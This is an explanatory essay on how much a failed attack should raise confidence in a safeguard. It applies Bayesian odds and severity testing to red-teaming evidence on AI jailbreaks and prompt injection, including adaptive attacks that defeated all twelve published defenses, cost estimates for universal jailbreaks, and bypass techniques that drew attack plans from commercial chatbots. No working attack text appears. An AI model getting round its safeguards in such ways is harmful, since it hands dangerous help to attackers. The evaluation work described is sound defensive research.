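# How much a single survived attack should raise confidence that a safeguard works

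## What a survived attack is, and how evidence changes a belief

A safeguard is anything people put in place to stop an attacker from causing a particular harm. Examples include a door lock, a cipher that scrambles a message, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model. A survived attack is one that someone has recorded as a failed attempt to defeat a safeguard. Makers of safeguards often point to survived attacks as a reason to trust their products. Each survived attack is evidence, and probability theory offers a way to work out how much trust a single one justifies.

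Suppose a company announces that a skilled attacker spent a week trying to get past the filter on its AI model, and failed. A reader could take any of four claims from this:

1. This attempt failed.
2. Attempts of this kind fail.
3. The safeguard resists a determined attacker.
4. The harm that the safeguard is there to prevent is now unlikely.

The company has direct evidence only for claim 1. Each later claim is broader and needs other evidence, though a hurried reader can go from accepting the first to accepting the last without noticing.

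Real announcements resemble the invented one. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. It added that no tester had yet found a "universal jailbreak". How much this shows depends on what the terms in the statement mean.

### Terms

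*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which includes harm from accidents as well as attacks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a narrower class of technical measures that developers add to stop users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. The narrower class is the relevant one for survived attacks, because an attacker changes how well past success predicts future success. A bridge that stood up to last winter's storms will probably meet similar storms next winter, whereas an attacker who fails can look for another way in.

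A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only probably harmless requests that the filter blocks out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests with one technique.

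*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic on filters for AI models, sets quite a high bar for calling a jailbreak "universal". The technique must work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a field, and the answers must be detailed and specific. The paper's reason is that someone without training who wants to carry out a long technical process needs many correct answers and cannot check them. That concern is sensible, but it means an attack can fall short of "universal" and still get something. In the paper's tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, yet some participants did extract some harmful information. So even claim 1 depends on what the people keeping the record count as failure.

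Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. Much of the published evidence on AI safeguards comes from red-teaming.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea predates its use in AI, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. Under the method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), developers break broad claims into smaller ones that they can test. A survived attack normally supports one of the smaller claims, and the rest of the argument has to link that claim to the broad one.

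### How each claim can hold while the next one fails

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its prompts set off safeguards on every platform, which refused, removed information or suspended accounts. A tester who stopped at the first refusal could have truthfully reported that the attack had failed. GAO's testers went on to use common bypass techniques, and each platform produced a feasible plan for an attack in less than 12 hours. Claim 1 was therefore true of the blocked prompts even though claim 2 was false of prompting in general.

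Claim 2 is also difficult because someone has to define what "of this kind" covers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) were unusually explicit about this in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026, their team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, prepared 1,500 jailbreaks by combining known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 on the judgment of an experienced red-teamer. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found 385 against Grok 4.5 in the expert's set alone.

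For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this is decent support for claim 2 when the attacks are static, meaning that the attacker fixes them in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and changes the attack accordingly, because of their cost. They noted that adaptive attacks are often the most effective against the hardest models, where static attacks stop making progress. Claim 3 therefore stayed open for the two models that did best, and Timm and colleagues cautioned that the result did not guarantee security.

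There is also evidence that claim 3 can be false when shorter tests would have looked reassuring. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that its testers had broken every system they tried, though for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Someone who spent one hour on each of the harder models would probably have recorded only survived attacks, so the word "determined" in claim 3 needs figures attached to it. A usable definition of robustness is the ability to withstand a stated class of attackers, including those who adapt, for a stated amount of effort. A filter may be robust against an amateur with an afternoon and still fail against a team of specialists with a month.

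Even if claim 3 is entirely true and nobody will get past this company's filter, the harm may still be likely, because the attacker doesn't care which company's model they use. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they pointed out that a malicious user stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. Davies found open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

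A safeguard can also fail without giving the attacker much. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic looked into the report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, claim 1 was false, but the attacker gained almost nothing that was not already available. Claim 4 concerns what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An attack on one safeguard measures marginal risk only indirectly, whether the attack succeeds or fails.

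### Updating in odds form

A survived attack still raises the probability of the later claims, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines by how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favor of a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%.

The rule compares two rival hypotheses, A and B, after an observation E:

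$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Here P(A) is the probability of A before the observation E, P(A | E) is its probability afterwards, and P(E | A) is the probability of observing E if A is true. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable E is if A is true than if B is. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

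The proof divides the probability of A given E, which is P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E), by the same expression for B. P(E) cancels, so nobody has to estimate how probable the observation was overall, only how probable it was under one hypothesis relative to the other.

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, works through a medical case. One patient in five has a disease, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. A test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, so a patient who tests positive has a 3 in 7 chance of being sick, or about 43%.

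Counting patients confirms this. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. The test is positive for 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy, so 18 of the 42 people with a positive result, about 43%, have the disease. Many people expect a figure nearer 90% because they overlook how often the test is positive for healthy people.

A negative result from the same test occurs in 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones. That likelihood ratio of 1 to 7 lowers the odds of disease from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3%. A survived attack resembles a negative result, since somebody looked for a weakness and did not find one. The negative result is reassuring only because the test usually detects the disease when it is there. For a safeguard, the equivalent of the test's detection rate is the break chance, the probability that the attack would have succeeded if the safeguard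 were weak.

If the test also came out positive for 90% of healthy patients, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged. The University of Dundee's *5.6 Updating odds* makes this point about evidence in general. Even a result that is exactly what a hypothesis predicts is no reason to believe the hypothesis if the rival hypothesis predicts it equally well.

### Why the same observation moves people differently

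Two people who both follow the rule can reach very different probabilities if they start from different base rates. Suppose a second doctor uses the same test in a town where only one patient in 100 has the disease. A positive result also triples the odds there, from 1:99 to 3:99, so the patient has about a 3% chance of being sick. Both this figure and the first doctor's 43% are correct, even though the test result is the same.

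People can also agree on the starting odds but disagree about the likelihoods, and the same evidence can then move them in opposite directions. In another of its examples, Arbital's *Bayes' rule* describes a murder with two suspects, Professor Plum and Miss Scarlet, at odds of 1 to 2, and a victim killed with a lead pipe. Suppose one detective thinks that Plum would choose a lead pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet 20% of the time. The pipe then triples the odds that Plum did it, to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. For a colleague who swaps the two percentages, the odds fall to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%.

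Readers of the company's announcement are in the same position. Someone who has seen Davies's results will start with low odds that any filter withstands a determined attacker, and one failed attack will raise those odds only a little. Someone who knows the attacker's record, and believes this person breaks most weak filters within a day, will give the failed attack a lot of weight. A third reader might suspect that the company announces only the attacks its filters survive, and so barely change their estimate.

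People sometimes also disagree because they are judging different claims. This may have happened with the Amazon finding. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after learning of the report, and lifted them on June 30 after a joint review and a new filter. Anthropic treated the jailbreak as minor throughout its account. Given the same evidence, someone could be alarmed that an attacker can get past a safeguard but calm about whether doing so gives the attacker anything new. Anthropic also wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so the two sides had no shared scale to use.

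Much of the disagreement over a survived attack becomes easier to locate once people name the claim they have in mind and state their starting odds. What remains is the likelihood ratio, and the facts behind it. The questions to put to any report of a survived attack are these, in order:

1. How likely was the attack to succeed if the safeguard was weak, and what share of comparable safeguards turn out to be robust?
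2. Has anyone run a test that would have exposed a flaw, or is there merely no known success?
3. Who attacked, with what skill and how much time, and could they adapt?
4. Why did this attack become public, when others did not?
5. If the attack had succeeded, would anyone have noticed?
6. How did it fail, and how close did it come?
7. If there is a long record of survived attacks, how much does each one add to those before it?

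## How strong the evidence from one survived attack is

Suppose every safeguard is either robust or weak, and a given attack never defeats a robust safeguard but defeats a weak one with probability b, the break chance. Real safeguards don't divide so neatly, but this simplification gives a formula that is easy to adjust later.

A robust safeguard survives the attack with probability 1, and a weak one survives it with probability 1 − b. The likelihood ratio of a survived attack is therefore:

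$$\frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{weak})} = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

The attacker's skill, tools and time matter here only because they change b. The table gives the ratio for four values of b, and the probability that a safeguard is robust once it has survived, for starting probabilities of 5% and 50%.

| Break chance b | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
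|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84.0% | 99.0% |

The doubter's entry for an attack with a break chance of 0.9 works out as follows. The doubter starts at a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Survival multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or 34.5%.

If a safeguard survives an attack that would defeat half of all weak safeguards, the doubter's confidence rises only from 5% to 9.5%. The ratio stays small until b is close to 1 and then climbs steeply. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 adds four percentage points to the doubter's final figure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about fifty. The ratio depends on the share of weak safeguards the attack misses, which falls from one in ten to one in a hundred as b rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

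Rearranging the formula gives the break chance that an attack needs if surviving it is to justify a particular level of confidence:

$$b = 1 - \frac{\text{starting odds}}{\text{target odds}}$$

For a survived attack to raise the doubter's confidence from 5% to 50%, the attack must have had about a 94.7% chance of breaking a safeguard that doesn't work. Raising it from 5% to 90% requires a 99.4% chance. Someone who starts at 50% needs only an 88.9% chance to reach 90%.

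A successful attack is much more decisive than a survived one. If the attack never defeats a robust safeguard, one success proves that the safeguard is weak, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

### When nobody knows the break chance

People who report a survived attack rarely know b, and a hopeful guess can badly mislead them. Suppose a company hires an attacker who is either excellent, with a break chance of 0.99, or poor, with a break chance of 0.1, and the company can't tell which. The correct method is to average the two break chances, which gives 0.545, before calculating the likelihood ratio. The ratio is then about 2.2, which moves the doubter from 5% to about 10%. If the doubter had assumed that the attacker was excellent, the same result would have moved them to 84%.

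The answer is close to the one for the poor attacker because about 99% of the weak safeguards that survive this test faced that attacker.

The same reasoning limits the evidence from any single survived attack. If the attack had a 10% chance of being worthless, perhaps because of a bug in the attacker's software, then a weak safeguard had at least a 10% chance of surviving it, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, however good the attack would otherwise have been.

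Such bugs do occur. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that mishandling certain invisible characters could reduce an automated attack's success rate by 28%, and that such mistakes usually raise no obvious error. A researcher who made this mistake while testing a new defense would probably credit the defense with the reduction.

The strength of the evidence also depends on legitimate choices about how to run the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in six set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack succeeded on between 71% and 85% of the harmful requests in the five set-ups that gave the model its usual standing instructions, and on 47% in the one that didn't. Using each figure as the break chance for a single request gives likelihood ratios from 1.9 to 6.7.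 Two competent teams could therefore run what they both call the same attack and be justified in quite different amounts of confidence.

### When a robust safeguard can also fail

The assumption that a robust safeguard always holds is too strong for most purposes. Let a be the probability that the attack defeats a robust safeguard. The likelihood ratio of survival becomes:

$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If the attack also defeats a few robust safeguards, so that a is small but not zero, the result hardly changes. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.9, the ratio is 9 instead of 10, and the doubter ends at 32% instead of 34.5%. As a approaches b, the ratio falls toward 1, because the attack does less to distinguish robust safeguards from weak ones. An attack that defeats nearly everything can still be informative. If it defeats 90% of robust safeguards and 99% of weak ones, few safeguards of either kind survive,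 but the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.01, which is again 10.

The change matters more when the attack succeeds. A success has a likelihood ratio of a divided by b, which is zero only if a is zero. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, someone who initially gave the safeguard a 50% chance of being robust should still give it a 10% chance after the attack succeeds.

Whether *a* is close to zero depends on what "robust" means. It could reasonably mean that nobody will ever break the safeguard, or that breaking it takes an expert about 1,000 hours, and the same survived attack can support these two claims to very different degrees.

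Suppose an expert attacks a safeguard for ten hours and fails. As a simplification, suppose also that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour. A safeguard that takes an expert T hours to break on average then survives an attack of t hours with probability e^(−t/T), which gives these results for ten hours:

| Average time an expert needs to break it | Probability that it survives ten hours |
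|---|---|
| 10 minutes | practically 0 |
| 7 hours | 24% |
| 500 hours | 98% |
| 1,000 hours | 99% |
| Nobody can ever break it | 100% |

The likelihood ratio between any two rows is one probability divided by the other. Surviving the ten-hour attack almost rules out the ten-minute safeguard, and it multiplies the odds of a 1,000-hour safeguard over a seven-hour one by about 4. The ratio is only 1.01 between 1,000 hours and 500 hours, and the same between "never" and 1,000 hours. The result therefore helps a good deal in judging whether the safeguard is better than last year's, but hardly at all in judging whether it is unbreakable.

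Real experts learn as they go or run out of ideas, so their chance of success doesn't stay constant. Even so, surviving an attack gives little evidence about whether a safeguard would withstand far more effort than went into that attack.

A break refutes a claim that nobody can break a safeguard, but not necessarily a claim about how long breaking it takes. Under the same assumption, an expert who spends 1,000 hours on a safeguard that takes about 1,000 hours to break has about a 63% chance of succeeding, so that break would be no reason to withdraw the 1,000-hour estimate.

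Some evaluators already report results as costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. This is a statistical lower bound for an attacker who uses the same method, and the true cost could be far higher. The bound is useful because it shows that someone with a few hundred dollars and these techniques could not afford to find a universal jailbreak in either model, though $58 was enough for Grok 4.5. A criminal group or a government could easily afford $14,000, so the bound gives little reason to think the safeguards would stop them.

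### The starting probability

With a break chance of 0.9, one person ends up 34.5% confident that the safeguard works and another 90.9% confident, only because they started with different levels of confidence. People often overlook the starting point. This is an example of base-rate neglect, the habit of judging a probability from the evidence about one case while ignoring how common the outcome is among similar cases.

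The chance that a surviving safeguard is robust depends on how common robust safeguards were to begin with, as well as on how often the attack defeats weak ones. Suppose 10 of 200 safeguards are robust, and the attack defeats 90% of the weak ones. It defeats 171 of the 190 weak safeguards and misses 19. All 10 robust safeguards also survive, so only 10 of the 29 survivors are robust. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the attack's 90% success rate against weak safeguards that a survivor is 90% likely to be robust. That figure is about right only when roughly half of all safeguards are robust to begin with.

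The base rate depends on which safeguards count as comparable, and any safeguard belongs to many groups. For example, somebody could compare a new filter against biological misuse on a commercial chatbot with every published defense for AI models, with other commercial filters, with other safeguards against biological misuse, or with the same company's earlier products. The share that proved robust may differ a lot between these groups. A narrow group resembles the new filter more closely but contains fewer cases, so chance has more influence on the share.

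Some evidence supports grouping cases separately by the topic of the forbidden requests and by developer. Davies reported that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful topics. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

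Timm and colleagues found a similar split between developers. The earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted the study's fixed set of jailbreaks, as did the newer Claude and GPT models, while Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both had universal jailbreaks. If the next Claude model survives the same set, the result should surprise hardly anybody, so it will do little to change an informed reader's opinion.

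A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. A developer's year of work on a filter is therefore a better reason to choose a higher starting probability that the filter works than the model's intelligence is.

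Whichever group a reader picks, the base rate and the likelihood ratio have to use the same meaning of "robust". Four of the seven Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini models mentioned in connection with Timm and colleagues held against the fixed jailbreaks. A reader who starts from four in seven would be wrong to interpret the result as the probability that a safeguard resists specialists who adapt, because the record against specialists is much worse.

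### How AI defenses have fared against skilled attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of published defenses. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for somebody else.

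Of the 12 defenses, three added protective wording to the model's instructions, and three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were separate filters that flag suspicious text, and two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. For each one, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defense, using a large computing budget.

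Adaptive attacks got past all 12 defenses. The attack success rate, the share of test cases where the attack worked, was above 90% for most of the defenses, while the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on a standard set of tasks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The most effective filter, PIGuard, held the rate to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

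The original reports were not necessarily dishonest, since a defense can stop nearly every attack when the attacks have a low break chance. The clearest example in the paper is a fixed attack, included with a widely used set of test tasks, that had a 0% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. Any defense added to that model would have survived the attack, so survival would have had a likelihood ratio of 1. An automated attack that adapted to the model's responses succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

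Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Participants had to defeat specific defenses on specific models, and as a group they succeeded in every scenario. They produced 265 successful attacks on a defense called Spotlighting and 178 on one called Prompt Sandwiching.

The contest also gives rough values for b. The automated attack and the human contestants had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person broke each of them, so all 29 defended systems were weak in the strict sense. The automated attack broke 69% of them, so surviving it has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. The best of the three people who tried all 29 broke 75%, so surviving that person's attack has a ratio of 4.

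Individual submissions did much worse, with success rates from 0% to 44% across the results that Nasr and colleagues list for defended models, under somewhat stricter scoring. Even at 44%, a single failed submission has a ratio of only 1.8. In many scenarios the rate was below 5%, which makes the ratio barely more than 1. A report that "an attacker tried and failed" could describe one submission or a contestant's whole effort, and the whole effort is much stronger evidence.

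This is an old pattern in machine learning. Before language models became the main concern, researchers spent years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses from leading conferences in that field, citing work by Athalye and others in 2018 and Tramèr and others in 2020. They describe similar trends in several neighboring fields, including research on making models forget dangerous information.

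One defense for image classifiers has partly succeeded. It involves generating new attacks throughout training and training the classifier to withstand them. Nasr and colleagues say this has produced meaningful robustness, though only against the types of attack used in training. A base rate of zero would therefore be wrong for defenses in general.

The other long record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests commercial systems instead of defenses from research papers. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute says, as Davies did, that it found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. It adds that the forbidden information obtained this way was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. The institute had studied more than 30 systems, but many of its studies measure what models can do, so 30 is not the number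 of safeguards it attacked.

As of May 2026, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Claude Fable 5 is the most likely exception so far, since neither the institute nor any other tester had found a universal jailbreak in it by the time of Anthropic's June statement. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute's record covers only the systems it gets to test, so it will become harder to use as a base rate if developers begin to choose which ones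 those are.

### Whether these defenses were unusually easy to break

A critic could object that a team looking for a striking result will attack defenses it expects to break. If so, the failure of all 12 defenses would reflect how the team chose them and would be very weak evidence about defenses in general.

Nasr and colleagues say they selected defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Published scores would not have helped them find weak targets, since most of the 12 defenses had near-perfect ones. But experienced attackers can often spot a weak design without looking at its scores, so the selection may still have favored weak defenses.

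The objection is correct about one group, the "plan-then-execute" defenses, which Nasr and colleagues left out. In these defenses, the system decides what steps to take before it reads any material that an attacker might have tampered with, so hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan. The team's automated attack would therefore have been bound to fail in most of its scenarios. Nasr and colleagues name three such defenses and add that they suit only a limited set of tasks and make a system noticeably less useful. That is a fair criticism of the defenses as products, but it doesn't mean they are weak against attacks.

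Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a short record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which avoids a starting probability of zero that no survived attack could raise. For 0 robust defenses out of 12, the rule gives 1 in 14, or about 7%. Counting the three omitted defenses as robust would make the record 3 out of 15 and raise the estimate to 4 in 17, or about 24%.

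If an attack has a 0.9 chance of breaking a weak safeguard, surviving it raises the 7% to about 43% and the 24% to about 75%. If the chance is 0.5, they rise to 13% and 38%. The choice of sample matters, but even with the generous count, a safeguard that survives a mediocre attack is still more likely to be weak than robust.

Twelve cases are also too few to estimate a base rate precisely. If 5% of comparable defenses were robust, a random twelve would all fail about 54% of the time. If 22% were robust, they would still all fail about 5% of the time. A starting estimate of 5% or 20% is therefore consistent with this result, but 50% is too high unless there is a reason to think the safeguard belongs in a different group.

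There can be good reasons to start with higher confidence in a safeguard. The automated attack on the filters was given each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide from outsiders. Nasr and colleagues also ignored how many resources the attacks required, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. Someone who only needs a safeguard to take a lot of resources to break could reasonably start higher. Spotlighting lowered the automated attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so it counts as broken under the strict definition but as a modest improvement under one based on the resources an attack requires.

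The institute's record is less likely to reflect a choice of easy targets, because it covers leading commercial models, including some whose developers had invested heavily in protection. On this evidence, a starting probability between 5% and 25% seems defensible for the claim that a safeguard will resist specialists who have time to adapt. A higher starting probability would be justified if the safeguard uses a plan-then-execute design, or if the developer's earlier models held up against the same class of attacker.

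## Why the absence of a successful attack is not the same as evidence of robustness

The record of past defenses suggests a low starting probability, yet people often feel that a safeguard deserves more trust than that simply because nobody has broken it. Written out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has broken this safeguard.
2. If attackers could break it, one of them would have done so by now.
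3. Therefore attackers cannot break it.

If no successful attack on a safeguard is known, and one would be known if the safeguard were weak, then the safeguard is not weak. Most people who make this argument state only the first premise, which is also true of a safeguard that nobody has ever attacked. The second premise assumes that capable people tried, that they tried hard enough to defeat a weak safeguard, and that news of a success would have got out. Nobody can be certain of all this, so in practice the second premise is only more or less probable. For a single attack with a known outcome, that probability is the break chance, which is the chance that the attack would have succeeded if the safeguard were weak.

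### When an absence counts as evidence

The argument from ignorance is the fallacy of treating a claim as true only because nobody has shown it to be false. It is easy to confuse with sound reasoning. "No known side effects" is true of a drug that 10,000 patients took in a careful trial, and also of a powder that nobody has ever swallowed. It is evidence against common side effects only for the drug, because the trial would probably have revealed them.

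Geologists and other scientists who study the distant past often have to decide whether missing evidence is evidence of absence. Brewer, who works on the philosophy of the geosciences, defends treating it that way, arguing that this helps researchers investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions on which the inference depends. For a safeguard, those include assumptions about how many real attempts there were to defeat it.

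The number of informative trials in a safety test can be much smaller than the number of episodes run. *False Floors* (2026), a paper on safety tests of language models, describes 130 test episodes in which an AI agent worked under a protective policy and no attack succeeded. If all 130 were independent trials, the true success rate would be at most 2.8%, with 95% confidence. But the episodes shared reruns and covered only two combinations of subject and harm, and just 10 of them were informative. Zero successes in 10 trials is compatible with a success rate as high as 30.8%. None of the episodes involved an adaptive attacker, so even the higher figure applies only to attacks of the kind tested.

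### Two accounts of a passed test

Philosophers disagree about whether a test that would seldom have found a flaw gives a little support or none at all.

The absence of a successful attack is a case of absence of evidence. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) that the proverb "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" means that the absence is usually not very much evidence. He relied on the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. One of his examples is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Fossils form so rarely that the search would probably fail even if the species had a common ancestor, so its failure counts only slightly against common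 ancestry.

On this view, surviving an attack supports robustness if the attack had any chance b of breaking a safeguard that isn't robust, because the ratio 1/(1 − b) is then greater than 1. Bayesians agree, and also multiply the ratio by the starting odds that the safeguard is robust.

Karl Popper thought that anyone who looks for confirmations of a theory will find them, and that passing a test counts in a theory's favor only if the test was a genuine attempt to refute the theory. He called a theory that has survived such attempts "corroborated", but insisted that corroboration describes how the theory has done so far and does not make it probable.

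Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gave this idea a more exact form. According to Mayo's severity requirement, a hypothesis H passes a severe test T with result x only if:

- x agrees with H; and
- if H were false, T would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well than x does.

A survived attack meets the first condition, since a robust safeguard should survive. The probability in the second condition is the break chance, b, so Sober and Mayo use the same number. Sober turns b into a ratio, however small it is, while Mayo asks whether b is high and treats a pass with a low b as no evidence.

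### A child, an expert and a test that could not fail

A child rattles the door of a bank vault, and the door stays shut. If the vault had a weakness that a professional burglar could use, the child might have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. The likelihood ratio in favor of the vault being secure is then about 1.001, which would raise someone's confidence that it is secure from 50% to about 50.03%. Sober would call this support and Mayo would not, but the increase is too small to justify storing money in the vault.

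The child's attempt is a much better test of whether the door is locked. Rattling would probably have opened an unlocked door, so on both accounts the child's failure is good evidence that the door is locked. An attempt can therefore be a severe test of a modest claim without testing a more ambitious one at all.

If an expert could open most weak vaults within a month but fails to open this one, that failure is real evidence by either standard. Mayo's requirement also helps show which claims a month of failed work supports. The table below again assumes that the expert's chance of success is the same in every hour. Each row gives the probability that 30 days of work would have broken a vault that takes exactly the stated time to break on average. Of the cases where the claim is false, this is the hardest to detect.

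| Claim about the average time an expert needs | Severity of the 30-day test |
|---|---|
| More than 10 days | 95% |
| More than 30 days | 63% |
| More than 1 year | 8% |
| More than 10 years | 0.8% |

The month-long attack is a severe test of the ten-day claim but almost irrelevant to the ten-year claim. A company that advertises the vault as "tested by an expert for a month" has good evidence only for the claims near the top of the table.

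If the vault could not have failed the test, passing gives no support on both accounts. Such tests can be hard to recognize when a system has several layers of protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, tested systems that placed an additional controller after the model provider's own safeguard. Two of these systems passed the study's test of whether they selectively blocked harmful requests rather than harmless ones. When the researchers separated the layers, the provider's safeguard accounted for 55.3 points of the result and the two added controllers for −4.3 and 0.0 points. The controllers had appeared to pass only because the provider's safeguard was already doing the blocking.

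Crediting the wrong safeguard for a failed attack may become a more common mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters, and other monitors. A survived attack on such a system is evidence about the whole stack, and finding out which layer stopped the attack takes further work.

### Where the two accounts really disagree

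The dispute about the child is mostly about the word "evidence". One side calls the support tiny and the other calls it zero, but both would make the same decisions. They can also agree on how weak tests add up. If 22 unrelated attacks each have a 0.1 chance of breaking a weak safeguard, surviving all of them gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. A severe tester can treat the series as one test that would have exposed a weak safeguard about 90% of the time.

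A Bayesian who starts with a low base rate of robust safeguards may still think a safeguard is probably weak after it survives a strong attack. Mayo rejects this use of base rates. The share of robust safeguards in a group is a fact about the group, and Mayo considers it a fallacy to treat that share as the probability that a particular safeguard is robust.

A Bayesian approach is better for deciding whether to rely on a safeguard, because it accounts for how common robust safeguards are. When they are rare, someone who trusts every safeguard that survives an attack will often be wrong. Severity is more useful for deciding what a developer may claim in public, because a developer and a critic can agree on how likely the attack was to expose a flaw without agreeing on how common robust safeguards are.

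The accounts also disagree when the developer chooses the claim after seeing the results. Suppose a filter is weak on all 20 topics it covers, and the developer runs one attack per topic, each with a 95% chance of exposing the weakness. There is still a 64% chance that at least one attack fails, and the developer can then announce that the filter is robust on that topic. By the law of likelihood, the failed attack favors robustness on that topic by a ratio of 20, regardless of how the developer chose the topic. A severe tester objects that the procedure would usually produce such an announcement even for a worthless filter. Bayesians can be similarly cautious, because successful attacks on the other topics are a good reason to start with lower odds that the filter is robust on the remaining one.

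### Why a break settles more than a survival

To call a safeguard unbreakable is to make a claim about every possible attack. One successful attack refutes that claim, but failed attacks cannot prove it because they never cover every possibility. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly argued around 1970 that testing a program can show that it has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-digit binary numbers, which has 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 quadrillion. Testing them all at 20 microseconds each would take more than 11,000 years.

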